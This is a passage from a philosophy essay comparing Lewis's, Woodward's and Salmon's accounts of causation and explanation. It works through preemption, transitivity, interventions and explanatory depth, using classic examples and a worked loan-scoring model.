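Lewis notes that a description of Melbourne's rail and tram network could fail in the same seven ways, and he concludes that there is "no special subject: pragmatics of explanation". An explanation's quality depends on whether its information is true, how much information it gives, and whether that information suits the listener's question. Other philosophers have also wanted a good explanation to show that the event was probable, or that familiar processes or simple laws produced it. Lewis replies that it should show these things only if they are true. Likewise, if someone suspects that the CIA is behind everything, we should tell them whether it was involved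 in the event we are explaining.

This standard may be too thin. Hitchcock and Woodward later objected that it gives Lewis no way to measure how deep an explanation is. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* raises a separate problem for his theory of causation. A smoker with lung cancer would not have the disease if he had not smoked, or if he had no lungs. The theory counts both the smoking and the lungs as causes, but we normally call only the smoking a cause. Lewis leaves such choices to the philosopher Paul Grice's general maxims of conversation, such as the requirement to be relevant. The entry objects that our choices depend on what we compare the effect with, which Grice's maxims do not mention. Lewis can answer part of this objection with the contrastive questions from his theory of explanation. If we ask why this man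 became ill rather than staying healthy, his lungs are not part of the answer, because a healthy man would have had them too.

Absences raise the same problem of selection. They were difficult for Salmon but fit easily into an account based on dependence. If a plant died but would have lived had the gardener watered it, the gardener's failure to water it was a cause of its death. But the plant would also have lived if the Queen had watered it, so her failure was a cause too. Lewis accepts that there are vast numbers of such causes, such as the absence of nerve gas that is keeping us alive right now, but says that we usually have good reasons not to mention them. He thinks that giving such cases another name, as Dowe does with "quasi-causation", only postpones the problem. The abundance of causes is not a problem for the theory of explanation as long as the listener's question narrows them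 down.

### Two stone-throwers and one bottle

In a case of *preemption*, one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. Suppose Suzy and Billy both want to break a bottle, and Billy will throw his stone only if Suzy does not throw hers. She throws, so he doesn't, and the bottle breaks. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken without her throw.

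Lewis introduced chains partly to handle such cases. Suzy's stone would not be halfway to the bottle if she had not thrown it. If it had vanished at that point, the bottle would have survived, because Billy had already put his stone down. So the breaking depends on the stone in flight, which depends on the throw. No such chain starts with Billy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses two assassins in the same example, notes that this answer relies on the ban on backtracking. Without the ban, we could argue that if the stone had not been in flight, Suzy would not have thrown it, and so Billy would have thrown his.

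The loan model contains a case of this kind, if we can treat its steps as events. The applicant's debt of 20 makes a equal to 10, which takes 10 off the score through c and also reduces b, the penalty for the missed payment, from 8 to zero. If the debt had been 10, a and c would have been zero, but b would have been 8 and the score 30 − 0 − 8 = 22, so the bank would still have refused. The refusal therefore does not depend on the debt. But it does depend on c, because setting c alone to zero raises the score to 30. Since c depends on the debt, the debt caused the refusal by Lewis's definition, and the missed payment was only a backup. Researchers have found backup parts in real networks too.

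Now suppose that Suzy and Billy both throw, and that her stone breaks the bottle just before his reaches the same spot. This is *late preemption*. If Suzy's stone had vanished on its way, Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. The breaking therefore does not depend on her throw or on any event in between, so no chain of dependence links the two, although her throw is clearly the cause. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl use a case of two fires to make the same point, that an effect need not depend on its cause, even indirectly.

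One could reply that the later breaking would have been a different event. Lewis rejects this because we do not normally think of events as so fragile. He once postponed a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted that very event to take place.

Lewis had earlier tried another solution, called *quasi-dependence*. If Billy had been absent, the breaking would have depended on Suzy's throw, and everything between her throw and the breaking would have been almost exactly the same. Lewis argued that her throw must therefore be a cause in both cases. He later gave five reasons for abandoning this idea. One is that causation sometimes depends on things that are not between the cause and the effect. For example, if a fighter pilot shoots down an interceptor that would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber goes on to hit its target, the bombing depends on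 the pilot's action. The bombing would not have depended on the pilot's action if the interceptor had been about to receive an order to return to base.

Late preemption is a serious problem for Lewis's 1973 theory of causation but not for his theory of explanation, which requires only that Suzy's throw belong to the causal history on the correct account of causation. On Salmon's account it does, because her stone hit the bottle and Billy's did not.

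### Causation as influence

In 2000 Lewis changed what counts as a link in the chain. In his earlier theory, a link depended only on whether the effect would have occurred without the cause. In the new one, it depends on whether, when and how the effect would have occurred if the cause had been different. An *alteration* of an event is either a slightly different version of it or a similar event in its place, and Lewis deliberately leaves open which. The actual event counts as one of its own alterations.

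An event c *influences* a distinct event e if there is a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of c (c₁, c₂, …) and a range of alterations of e (e₁, e₂, …), at least some of which differ from each other, such that if c₁ had occurred, e₁ would have occurred; if c₂ had occurred, e₂ would have occurred; and so on. One event causes another if a chain of influence connects them. Lewis compares this to wiggling parts of an unfamiliar machine to find out which other parts move.

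If Suzy had thrown a heavier stone or aimed at the bottle's neck, the bottle would have broken differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. The theory also covers cases where nothing interrupts the backup cause. Suppose a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the higher rank, advance. They would have retreated if the major had ordered a retreat, but a different order from the sergeant would have had no effect.

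The result depends on which alterations are too distant to count. If Billy had thrown earlier than Suzy, he would have changed how and when the bottle broke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Lewis needs some measure of distance that excludes this alteration but allows similar alterations of Suzy's throw. The same problem arises in the loan model. If the applicant had missed no payments, the score would still have been 20, but with two missed payments it would have been 30 − 10 − 6 = 14. So whether the missed payment influenced the score depends on whether a second missed payment is a small enough change. Lewis hoped that the vagueness of "too distant" would match the vagueness of our ordinary idea of a cause.

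The theory also seems to imply that events have too many causes. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences the fire, but we would normally say that it caused the delay, not the fire. Similarly, if a man eats dinner before he takes poison, the dinner may slow his death, but hardly anyone would call it a cause. Lewis accepts that something that delays an event can be one of its causes, but he treats much smaller influences as negligible, such as the gravitational pull of Billy's stone on Suzy's.

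This objection is weaker against the theory of explanation, because contrastive questions can distinguish the cases. The rain explains why the forest burned in February rather than January, but not why it burned rather than survived.

### Boulders and purple flames

Both versions of Lewis's theory make causation *transitive*, which means that if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. Two examples make this hard to believe. In Ned Hall's, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to keep walking, but it seems wrong to say that the boulder caused him to keep walking. In Douglas Ehring's, Jones puts potassium salts into a fire, which turns the flame purple. The purple flame then ignites something nearby, but the salts do not seem to have caused the ignition.

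L. A. Paul answers Ehring by distinguishing aspects of an event. The salts caused the flame's purple color, but the flame's contact with the material caused the ignition, so the two steps do not form a chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the boulder example needs a different answer.

Lewis discusses several cases like the boulder and accepts the surprising conclusion. He thinks we resist it partly because we confuse what generally happens with what happened in the particular case. Boulders generally stop hikers, but this one made the hiker duck, which kept the hiker going. We may also resist it because the hiker would have kept walking without the boulder. But anyone who accepts that Suzy's throw broke the bottle already accepts that an effect could have occurred without its cause. Lewis adds that historians trace chains of events and conclude, without further argument,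 that the earlier events caused the later ones. Halpern and Pearl disagree and hold that causation is not always transitive. Lewis could not easily agree with them, because he relies on chains to solve the case in which Billy puts his stone down.

This problem also affects Lewis's theory of explanation, because he builds causal histories step by step in the same way. The boulder therefore belongs to the causal history of the hiker's walk, and mentioning it counts as explanatory information. Yet "because a boulder fell" is a strange answer to why he is still walking. If we ask why he is walking rather than lying injured, Lewis can leave out the boulder, because it would have been part of the history of the injury too. If we ask only why he is walking, Lewis cannot exclude the boulder this way, though he could say that the answer is true but misleading. Someone could instead keep his theory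 of explanation and give up transitivity, but would then need another way to decide how far back a causal history extends.

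## Woodward's interventionist account

Like Lewis, James Woodward bases causation on counterfactuals, but he models them on experiments rather than comparisons between possible worlds. If changing one thing in the right way would change another, the first is a cause of the second. Statisticians and experimenters have long thought about causes this way. Philosophers were more doubtful, partly because earlier versions relied on human action. For example, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. This definition is hard to apply to the very early universe, when no agent could have existed.

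Defining an intervention as a free human action can give the wrong answer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward imagines an experimenter who checks the atmospheric pressure and freely chooses to set a barometer's dial to match it. Storms will still follow low readings, although the dial does not cause them. On Woodward's view, a change counts as an intervention because of how it comes about, regardless of who or what makes it. He developed this view most fully in *Making Things Happen* (2003).

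### Variables, equations and interventions

A *variable* is a property that can take more than one value, such as a plant's height, or whether a patient takes a drug (1 for yes, 0 for no). *Structural equations* show how each variable depends on others, with the effect on the left and its causes on the right. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this framework, treats each equation as a separate mechanism that someone could change without changing the others.

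If we treat the steps of the loan model as causes and effects, its rules, such as c = a and S = I − c − b, are structural equations. To find what would happen if someone set a to 0, we replace the rule for a with "a = 0" and keep the other rules. The applicant's debt stays at 20, because it does not depend on a. But c falls to 0, the penalty b for the missed payment rises to 8, and the score becomes 30 − 0 − 8 = 22.

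Structural equations contain information that a record of past cases does not. Since c always equals a, someone could rewrite the rule for the score as S = I − a − b, and both versions would fit every application the bank has scored. But if someone set c to 0 and left a unchanged, the original rule would give a score of 30 and the rewritten rule would give 20. For Woodward, the equations that correctly predict the results of such changes are the ones that describe the causes.

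Pearl's basic *intervention* sets a variable to a value. Woodward uses four conditions to define an intervention I on a variable X with respect to a variable Y. In a drug trial, I is the researchers' assignment of patients, X is whether a patient takes the drug, and Y is whether the patient recovers.

1. I is the only cause of X. The assignment alone determines who takes the drug, so patients cannot decide for themselves.
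2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. The trial breaks this condition if patients recover because being chosen for treatment makes them hopeful.
3. Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The trial breaks this condition if doctors choose patients for treatment because they are healthier.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y. The trial must not change the patients' diets, but the drug may kill bacteria if that is how it works.

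Woodward (2000) applies a similar definition to the barometer in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*. Suppose someone repeatedly sets the dial to a reading chosen by a random number generator and nails it in place. The readings no longer follow the pressure, and we expect their association with storms to disappear, so the reading does not cause storms. The conditions do not require a person to intervene. A natural process can also meet them, and scientists call this a natural experiment.

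Interventions play much the same role as Lewis's small miracles, and both exclude backtracking. But the two theories can disagree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* show. Suppose C causes E directly and also through a hundred intermediate events. Would E have occurred without those events? On Woodward's account it would, because C would still have occurred and caused E directly. On Lewis's ranking, preventing all hundred events while keeping C takes a hundred miracles, while removing C takes only one. The world without C therefore seems closer, and E does not occur there. Woodward's answer is more plausible, since the question was about the intermediate events and not about C.

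### Direct, contributing and actual causes

X is a *total cause* of Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y. By this definition, debt is not a total cause of the bank's decision for an applicant with an income of 30 and one missed payment. With any debt up to 18, the score is 22, because a higher debt either leaves both penalties unchanged or raises c by as much as it lowers b. Above 18, the score only falls, so no level of debt would bring it to 25, even though the calculation uses debt.

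Woodward therefore defines two further kinds of cause. X is a *direct cause* of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y while we hold every other variable in the set fixed at some value. In the loan model, c is a direct cause of the score, but debt is not, because changing the debt does not change the score if we hold a, b and c fixed. X is a *contributing cause* of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y while we hold fixed the variables that are not on that chain. Debt is a contributing cause of the score. One chain runs from debt through a and c to the score, and if we hold b at 0, lowering the debt from 20 to 10 raises the score from 20 to 30.

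These definitions concern variables in general, whereas an *actual cause* is what caused a particular outcome. Roughly, the fact that X had a certain value is an actual cause of Y's value if there is a path from X to Y such that an intervention on X would change Y with the variables off that path held fixed at their actual values.

For our applicant, b was actually 0, so the calculation above shows that the debt was an actual cause of the refusal. The path from the missed payment runs through b, and the variables off that path, a and c, were both 10. With those values, the score cannot rise above 20 however many payments the applicant missed, so the missed payment was not an actual cause of the refusal.

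The same test gives the right answer in the case of late preemption that Lewis's 1973 theory got wrong, in which Suzy's stone breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives. Billy's stone never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and stop Suzy from throwing, the bottle survives, so her throw caused the bottle to break. Holding it fixed means imagining Billy's stone flying at an intact bottle and somehow not hitting it, which is odd, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that geneticists do something similar. If one group of genes produces a trait and a second takes over whenever the first fails, they can switch off the second group and then vary the first.

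Halpern and Pearl developed a closely related test. Their 2005 definition also lets us hold variables, within limits, at values they did not actually have. This helps when Suzy's and Billy's stones hit the bottle together and either alone would have broken it. Stopping Suzy's throw makes no difference if Billy still throws, but it does if we suppose that he did not. Halpern later proposed a version that holds variables only at their actual values.

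An actual cause may not give anyone control over the outcome. If the applicant paid off the debt that caused the refusal, the bank would refuse again because of the missed payment. This matters for Woodward's account, which began with the idea of control. Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, separates causes that someone could change to prevent the outcome from causes whose influence shows only when we hold other factors fixed. The debt is a cause of the second kind, so telling the applicant that it "caused" the refusal could easily mislead them.

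Tests of this kind also let us reject transitivity. Hitchcock (2001), in *Intransitivity of Causation*, requires an "active route" between cause and effect, and argues that the apparent counterexamples to transitivity lack one. For example, a boulder causes a hiker to duck, and ducking causes him to keep walking. But the boulder does not cause him to keep walking, because he would have done so without it, whether or not we hold fixed that he ducked.

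### Answering what-if questions

Woodward's explanations look rather like Hempel's. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give them the following form:

- a generalization, Y = g(X), where X may stand for several variables
- the actual values, X = x
- the conclusion, Y = g(x)

The stated values must be at least approximately true. The generalization must correctly describe how Y would change under some interventions on X, but it need not be a law. We can then use it to answer *what-if questions* about how the outcome would have differed had a cited factor taken another value.

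One of their examples is a plant whose height depends on water and fertilizer. If we leave out a term for unknown influences, the equation is height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer. If a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre, a₂ is 0.5 centimetres per gram, and the plant received 20 litres of water and 40 grams of fertilizer, its height is 2 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 centimetres. Hempel could have accepted this derivation if the equation were a law. Woodward cares that we can use the same equation to calculate how tall the plant would have been under other conditions. With 25 litres of water it would have been 70 centimetres tall, and without fertilizer it would have been 40.

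Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, adds that if water and fertilizer work through separate mechanisms, someone could in principle change a₁ without changing a₂. If root damage halved the effect of water, the plant would be 20 + 20 = 40 centimetres tall. He does not claim that real plants are this simple. The equation would fail if someone gave the plant far too much water or heated it to 1,000 °C. Woodward thinks we can still use it to explain the plant's height within the range where it holds, even if we can't say exactly where that range ends. Coulomb's law, which describes the force between electric charges, also breaks down at very small distances, so he sees only a difference of degree between it and the plant equation.

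What-if questions also separate relevant factors from irrelevant ones. Physicists can use Coulomb's law to derive the electric field around a long charged wire. The derivation shows how the field would change if the wire carried more charge or were bent into a loop. It also shows that the field would be the same whether the wire was copper or iron, so the type of metal does not belong in the explanation.

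On Woodward's account, John Jones's birth control pills do not explain why he doesn't become pregnant. He would not become pregnant whether or not he took them, so no intervention on his taking them would change the outcome. "No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant" is true, but it does not identify anything that his pregnancy or lack of it depends on. The form number fails in the same way. The account also correctly implies that a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, and not the reverse. Replacing the pole with a taller one would lengthen the shadow, but if we lengthen the shadow by waiting until the sun is lower, the pole stays the same height.

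Salmon needed both processes and statistical relevance to rule out the pills as an explanation. Woodward's account does not require a process, so it has no special difficulty with absences such as the gardener's failure to water a plant.

### From the threshold to greater depth

At a minimum, Hitchcock and Woodward require an explanatory generalization to continue to hold under at least one *testing intervention*, which is a change to the explanatory variable X that would change the outcome Y. Woodward's example of a generalization that fails is "all the coins in my pocket are dimes". It would remain true if the weather changed, but putting a penny in the pocket would not turn the penny into a dime.

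Explanations above the threshold differ in depth. The *invariance* of a generalization is the range of interventions under which it holds, and we can usually answer more what-if questions with a more invariant generalization. Hitchcock and Woodward describe several ways one generalization can improve on another, often using Galileo's law of falling bodies as an example. The law is h = 4.9t², where h is the height in metres and t the time in seconds, so a stone dropped from 44.1 metres takes three seconds to land.

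The simplest way to improve a generalization is to make it more accurate. We could replace 4.9 with a more precise value for the place where the stone falls. A generalization can also be improved by making it hold over a wider range. Newton's laws are accurate at speeds much lower than that of light, and special relativity is also accurate at high speeds and makes small corrections at low ones. If the ranges of two generalizations only partly overlap, it may be reasonable to prefer one that holds whether we raise or lower X over one that holds only when we lower it.

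Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that an explanatory generalization should hold for all values close to the actual one, which is somewhat stricter than requiring it to pass a single test. An equation could agree with Galileo's law at a list of chosen heights and be wrong at all the heights in between. It would pass some testing interventions, but they compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day.

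A generalization is also better if it holds however the change comes about. The plant equation uses the total amount of water, but pouring most of that water on the last day of the season would not make the plant much taller. An equation with a separate variable for each week's water would handle this better.

They think the most fundamental improvement is to turn background conditions into variables. In Galileo's law, the earth's mass and radius are fixed background conditions. For short drops, Newton's second law and his law of gravitation imply that h = ½(GM/R²)t², where G is a constant and M and R are the planet's mass and radius. By this equation, the same stone would take about 4.9 seconds to fall on Mars. The equation also shows why Galileo's law holds on earth and how a change in the earth's mass would make it false.

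The loan model allows a similar comparison. A clerk might explain our applicant's refusal with the rule "score = income + 10 − debt". This rule gives the correct score of 20 and correctly implies that an income of 35 would have been enough for a loan. But for this applicant it works only with debts of at least 18. With a debt of 15, it predicts a score of 25 and a loan, but the real score would be 22. The full equations explain the refusal more deeply because they also hold for lower debts and include the missed payment.

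These virtues can conflict. A detailed theory of how plants grow would be deeper than the equation for water and fertilizer but might predict this plant's height less accurately. Franklin-Hall also objects in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (2016) that the standard always favors the most detailed level of description.

A generalization does not become deeper by applying to more kinds of object. If we join Galileo's law to the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of gases, the combined law covers both stones and gases, but it adds no information about what determines how long a stone takes to fall. Hitchcock and Woodward also imagine two neural circuits, one found in animals from snails to humans and the other in a single species of snail. If the generalizations about the two circuits hold under exactly the same interventions, they explain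 equally deeply. Knowing that humans also have the first circuit does not help explain why it fired in a particular snail.

This kind of breadth is central to Philip Kitcher's theory, which holds that a good explanation derives many facts from a few patterns of argument. Kitcher rejected the pills as an explanation of Jones's case because explaining it by his sex unifies more facts. But Newton's laws also unify more facts than Galileo's law, and Hitchcock and Woodward object that by the same reasoning Galileo's law should explain nothing. Their threshold excludes the pills completely but allows Galileo's law as a shallower explanation.

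They accept Lewis's point that we can improve an explanation by adding more of the causal history, such as why the plant got so much water. But on his 1973 theory, saying that one event caused another only answers what would have happened without the cause, while the plant equation answers many such what-if questions. Lewis's later theory of influence narrows this gap because it covers many alterations of the cause, but he did not use it to measure the depth of explanations.

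### Objections and replies

An intervention has to cause a change in X, and the four conditions mention causes throughout, so Woodward seems to define causation in terms of itself. He accepts that his account cannot reduce causal claims to non-causal ones, as Lewis hoped to, but he denies that it is viciously circular. To test whether a drug causes recovery, we need to know how the researchers assigned it and what else affects recovery, but not whether the drug works. If we had to know that already, Woodward argues, nobody could learn about causes from experiments. This is a good answer for anyone who wants to understand or test causal claims, but it won't satisfy those who want to know what causation consists of.

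Some interventions seem impossible. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but anything massive enough to move the moon might also pull on the sea directly, which would break the second condition. Woodward replies that we can still use Newton's theory to work out how the tides would change if only the moon's pull changed, and that this is enough. Nancy Cartwright objects that he refuses to apply the concept of cause where one particular test is unavailable. He answers that the intervention doesn't have to be one that anyone could carry out, and that ordinary observations can also be evidence of what it would do.

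Woodward is stricter about changes that we cannot coherently describe. Nobody knows what it would mean to turn a raven into a kitten, so he doubts that being a raven causes a bird to be black. He prefers to cite the genes that control its color. Some statisticians make a similar objection to treating race or gender as a cause.

We could avoid the problem by letting ourselves set any variable in an equation to any value, possible or not. But then we could also rearrange the equation for the tides, set the tides to a new value and calculate a different pull from the moon, which would wrongly suggest that the tides cause the moon's gravity. The problem is less serious in a computer model, since anyone with access can enter a different input or overwrite an activation.

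Baumgartner argues in *The Logical Form of Interventionism* that Woodward has also been inconsistent about what follows when an intervention is impossible. On its most likely reading, Woodward's 2003 definition of a direct cause makes the causal claim false in such cases. In a 2008 paper, Woodward instead treats such claims as ill-defined. Baumgartner tests both readings on the claim that every variable causes itself. Nobody can intervene on a variable with respect to itself, so the first reading makes the claim false, as it should be, but the second makes it meaningless.

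Another objection is that the causes we find depend on the variables we choose. If we describe the loan model using only its inputs and the decision, debt is not an actual cause of our applicant's refusal, because there is no b to hold at zero. It becomes one when we add a, b and c. Michael Strevens argued that causation would then be relative to one's perspective. In response, Woodward changed the definition of a contributing cause, so that X is one if it counts as one relative to some suitable set of variables. *Interventionism Defended* argues that Strevens's objection fails, and notes that adding variables only describes the same phenomenon in more detail.

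This seems right for the loan model, where the added variables are real steps in the calculation. But more detail does not always improve the verdict about actual causes. Suppose we add a variable for whether the boulder is about to hit the hiker's head. If we hold it at "yes" but remove the boulder's earlier fall, the hiker has no warning, does not duck and gets hit. The boulder's fall now counts as a cause of his continuing to walk. We could rule out the case where the boulder arrives without having fallen, but we would need a reason that does not also rule out Billy's stone failing to hit the bottle.

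In *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, Hall (2006) thinks Woodward says too little about what variables are and what makes structural equations true. He suggests dividing a system into well-defined parts and using variables for the physical state of each part at a particular time. He accepts that this still permits many choices.

Many philosophers also hold that something non-counterfactual, such as a law of nature, must make a counterfactual true. If so, perhaps we should explain causation in terms of those laws instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the interventionists' reply that an ordinary scientific explanation of why the counterfactual is true is enough. For example, Newton's theory of gravity explains why a bottle would fall if I dropped it. Woodward doubts that anyone can describe the laws without using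 further counterfactuals.

Hall is more hopeful. Building on a proposal by Tim Maudlin, he starts from the complete physical state of the world at the moment Suzy throws a rock at a window. He changes only her part of it, so that she stands idle, and lets the laws of physics determine what happens next, which is that the window does not break. This method needs no miracles, because it does not matter how the world came to be in the altered state. But it relies on a prior idea of what Suzy would be doing if she were not throwing, and Hall accepts that it may not single out one altered state.

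## How the three accounts rank the same explanations

Suppose the applicant asks why the bank refused the loan, and four clerks each offer a different explanation:

- **A** is a printout of every value in the run, including the form number.
- **B** is "Your debt set the penalty at 10."
- **C** is "With an income of 35, you would have got the loan."
- **D** is "We grant a loan if I − max(0, D − 10, 8M) is at least 25."

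All four explanations are true. D does not mention the model's layers, but it gives the same decision as the model for every application. The model subtracts two penalties, c = a and b = max(0, 8M − a). When 8M is larger than a, b makes up the difference, so the penalties always add up to the larger of a and 8M. For our applicant, the total is max(0, 10, 8) = 10, and the score is 20.

Salmon, Lewis and Woodward never ranked a list like this, so the ranks below come from applying their standards to a new case, on the assumption that the steps of a calculation count as causes and effects. A rank of 1 is best, and "open" means that the original texts don't determine the rank.

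| Explanation | Salmon | Lewis | Woodward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Every value in the run | 1 | 1, if the applicant can use it | 4, but 1 if the rules come with it |
| B. Debt set the penalty at 10 | 2 (open after 1997) | 2 or 3, depending on the question | 3 (open) |
| C. An income of 35 would have been enough | joint 3 | 2 or 3, depending on the question | 2 (open) |
| D. The rule for granting loans | joint 3 (open after 2000) | open | 1 |

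### Reasons for the ranks

A is best by Salmon's 1984 standard because it traces every step of the calculation from the application form to the decision. B traces only part of that calculation. C describes something that did not happen. D relates inputs to decisions much as the gas law relates temperature to pressure, and Salmon did not accept the gas law as an explanation. D might do better if we can treat the lender's model as a single unit, as he later allowed for a gas.

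The form number is a problem for A. In 1997, Salmon compared his earlier theory to a map of a telephone network that shows the lines and connections but not the messages. The printout gives every value, so it includes the messages, but it doesn't mark which ones mattered. To meet Salmon's amended standard, the clerk would also have to say which values were statistically relevant to the refusal.

Lewis thinks it is better, other things being equal, to give more correct information about the causal history. A gives the most, although a bare list of values doesn't show which values depended on which. If the clerk presents everything on the printout as a cause, the explanation is partly false, because the refusal did not depend on the form number. Lewis accepts that falsehood comes in degrees, and one false item among many true ones may be a small fault. A more serious problem is that the applicant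 may not be able to find what they want in the printout.

The order of B and C depends on what the applicant asks. B is a good answer to "why did you refuse?", because it cites part of the causal chain that led to the refusal. But if the applicant asks "why did you refuse rather than approve?", the answer should leave out anything that would also have been in the history of an approval. With an income of 35, the applicant would have got the loan and the penalty would still have been 10. So C, unlike B, identifies a difference between the two histories.

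C fits Lewis's theory of causation less neatly. Lewis takes causes to be events, though he uses "event" broadly enough to include the presence of copper in a sample. If the applicant had not had an income of exactly 30, they might have had 31, and the bank would still have refused. The refusal depends on the applicant's income only if we take the event to be having an income below 35.

D is hard to place because Lewis denies that laws are themselves part of explanatory information but accepts that a theory can explain an event by implying something about its causes. D does imply that the decision depended on the applicant's income.

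Woodward's standard almost reverses Salmon's order. With D, the applicant can answer what-if questions about any combination of income, debt and missed payments, and can see that the form number makes no difference. With C, the applicant can answer only one such question, which is just enough to meet Woodward's threshold. The applicant cannot tell from C whether an income of 34 would have been enough.

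B names an actual cause but answers no what-if question about the decision, and the applicant might wrongly conclude that a smaller debt would have led to approval of the loan. Woodward's account has no common scale for comparing actual causes with answers to what-if questions, so it leaves the order of B and C open. A comes last because it records only one set of values. If the clerk adds the rules that produced those values, A moves above D, because the applicant could then also work out what would happen if someone overwrote a, b or c.

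### Whether the debt caused the refusal

The refusal does not depend on the debt alone, because the missed payment was a backup, and all three accounts have to deal with this. Lewis and Woodward still count the debt as a cause, Lewis because of the chain through c and Woodward because he holds b at 0.

Salmon's position is less clear. We can trace a path from the debt through c to the score, while the missed payment took nothing off the score because b was 0. This resembles his example of the bullet that shatters a window just before a baseball arrives. But from 1997 he also required statistical relevance. The bank refuses everyone with an income of 30 and one missed payment, whatever their debt, so debt is statistically irrelevant to refusal among these applicants.

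The bullet fails in the same way, because if a baseball is about to hit the window, the window will break with or without the bullet. When Salmon says that a window would not have broken without the baseball, he adds that he is assuming "no stray bullets intrude". He could similarly consider only applicants without missed payments. Among those with an income of 30, the bank refuses applicants with debt above 15 and approves the rest, so debt becomes relevant. But he would need a reason to ignore our applicant's missed payment. He can't just say that it was only a backup, because the account is supposed to establish that.

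The three accounts differ on the debt's part in the refusal, but on all three the debt helps to explain the score. With a debt of 18 or less, our applicant would have scored 22 instead of 20.

The verdict on the refusal also depends on which penalty the model applies first, and D leaves this out. If a second lender's model applies the penalty for missed payments first, then b = 8M and c = max(0, a − 8M). The two penalties still add up to the larger of a and 8M, so D is true of this model too. For our applicant, b is 8, c is 2, and the score is again 20. If we hold c at 2 and remove the missed payment, the score rises to 28 and the lender grants the loan. If we hold b at 8, no reduction in debt can raise the score above 22. So by both Lewis's and Woodward's tests, the missed payment caused the second lender's refusal, and the debt did not.

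Someone could therefore use D to answer every what-if question about the application form and still not know which entry caused the refusal. To find out, they would need to know how the model calculates its score. D may still be the more useful explanation for the applicant, because it shows that removing only the debt or only the missed payment would not have changed either lender's decision.

### Lewis and explanatory depth

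Hitchcock and Woodward's objection to Lewis, that naming a cause answers only one what-if question, also applies to the loan example. "Your low income was a cause" implies that some change in income would have changed the decision. D also implies how large a change the applicant would have needed.

Lewis could have answered them by counting patterns of influence as explanatory information. But they suspect he would have refused, because he held that laws can help us find out what caused an event without being part of the explanation.

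Lewis saw little point in pursuing this disagreement, because in practice nobody can learn about causes without also learning about laws. He thought it idle to ask whether someone who knew all the causes and none of the laws could explain everything, and he gave no weight to intuitions about "such preposterous situations".

Something close to this situation could arise with a computer model. A bank could tell the applicant every value that caused the refusal but keep its rules secret. The applicant would then know a lot about the causal history but not whether an income of 31 would have been enough. Hitchcock and Woodward seem to have the better argument here. Lewis could reply that the missing fact is separate information that the applicant also wants, but it is hard to see why it should not count as part of explaining the refusal.

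### Whether more detail makes a better explanation

For Woodward, A with the rules attached is better than D, which suggests that more detail always improves an explanation. Some philosophers, including Elliott Sober (1999), have defended this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sober argued that adding lower-level detail never spoils an explanation, and at worst makes it explain too much. He also argued that the lower-level details produce the higher-level result.

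The entry's answer uses Sober's own example, smoking and lung cancer. Tobacco smoke contains several carcinogens, each of which makes a difference to only some cases of the disease. Smoking makes a difference to most cases, which is why people who want to prevent lung cancer try to stop others from smoking.

Carl Craver, who proposed the test for which parts belong to a mechanism, has also asked for explanations to include a lot of detail. He called the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch" because it gave a role to channels in the cell membrane without describing the molecules that open and close them. But this demand for detail needs a limit. Quantum-level differences between atoms can also affect a nerve impulse slightly, yet explanations in biology normally stop at molecules.

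Craver and David Kaplan (2020) therefore looked for a norm that determines when an explanation is complete. The encyclopedia illustrates the difficulty with a gas. The norm should rank an explanation in terms of molecules above one in terms of temperature and pressure, but it should not require the exact forces between the molecules, although these also make some difference. For the loan, it would have to require a, b and c but not the voltages in the bank's computer.

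Michael Strevens's *kairetic* account, from his book *Depth* (2008), starts with all the detail and removes most of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, we begin with premises about the physical influences that led to an event, and derive from them that the event occurred. The derivation has to run from causes to effects. We then delete every premise that the conclusion does not need and weaken the others as far as we can. The remaining premises describe the *difference-makers*. If we want to know why a window shattered, we remove most facts about exactly how the stone hit it, because they affected only the way the glass broke.

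In the loan case, this procedure first removes the form number, then the exact figures. If an applicant's debt is above 10 and their income is less than 15 above their debt, the bank will refuse them whatever else is on the form. Our applicant's income was only 10 above their debt. The procedure also removes the missed payment, because the refusal follows without it, so the remaining explanation seems to be "your debt was above 10, and your income was less than 15 above it".

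But the refusal also follows without the debt, since the bank refuses anyone with a missed payment and an income below 33. Strevens might exclude this second explanation because he also requires the cases an explanation covers to be *cohesive*, meaning that the processes involved are close to one another from the point of view of physics. This rules out explaining a broken window by saying that either a rock or a sonic boom hit it. The second explanation covers some applicants whose missed payment lowered their score and others, like ours, whose debt alone lowered it. These cases may be too different to count as cohesive.

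It is not clear how Strevens should judge similarity. When two people throw stones at a bottle and one stone arrives just too late to break it, he has to say the two throws are not similar enough, even if the stones have the same mass and speed and follow almost the same path. Otherwise he would have to count the late throw as a cause.

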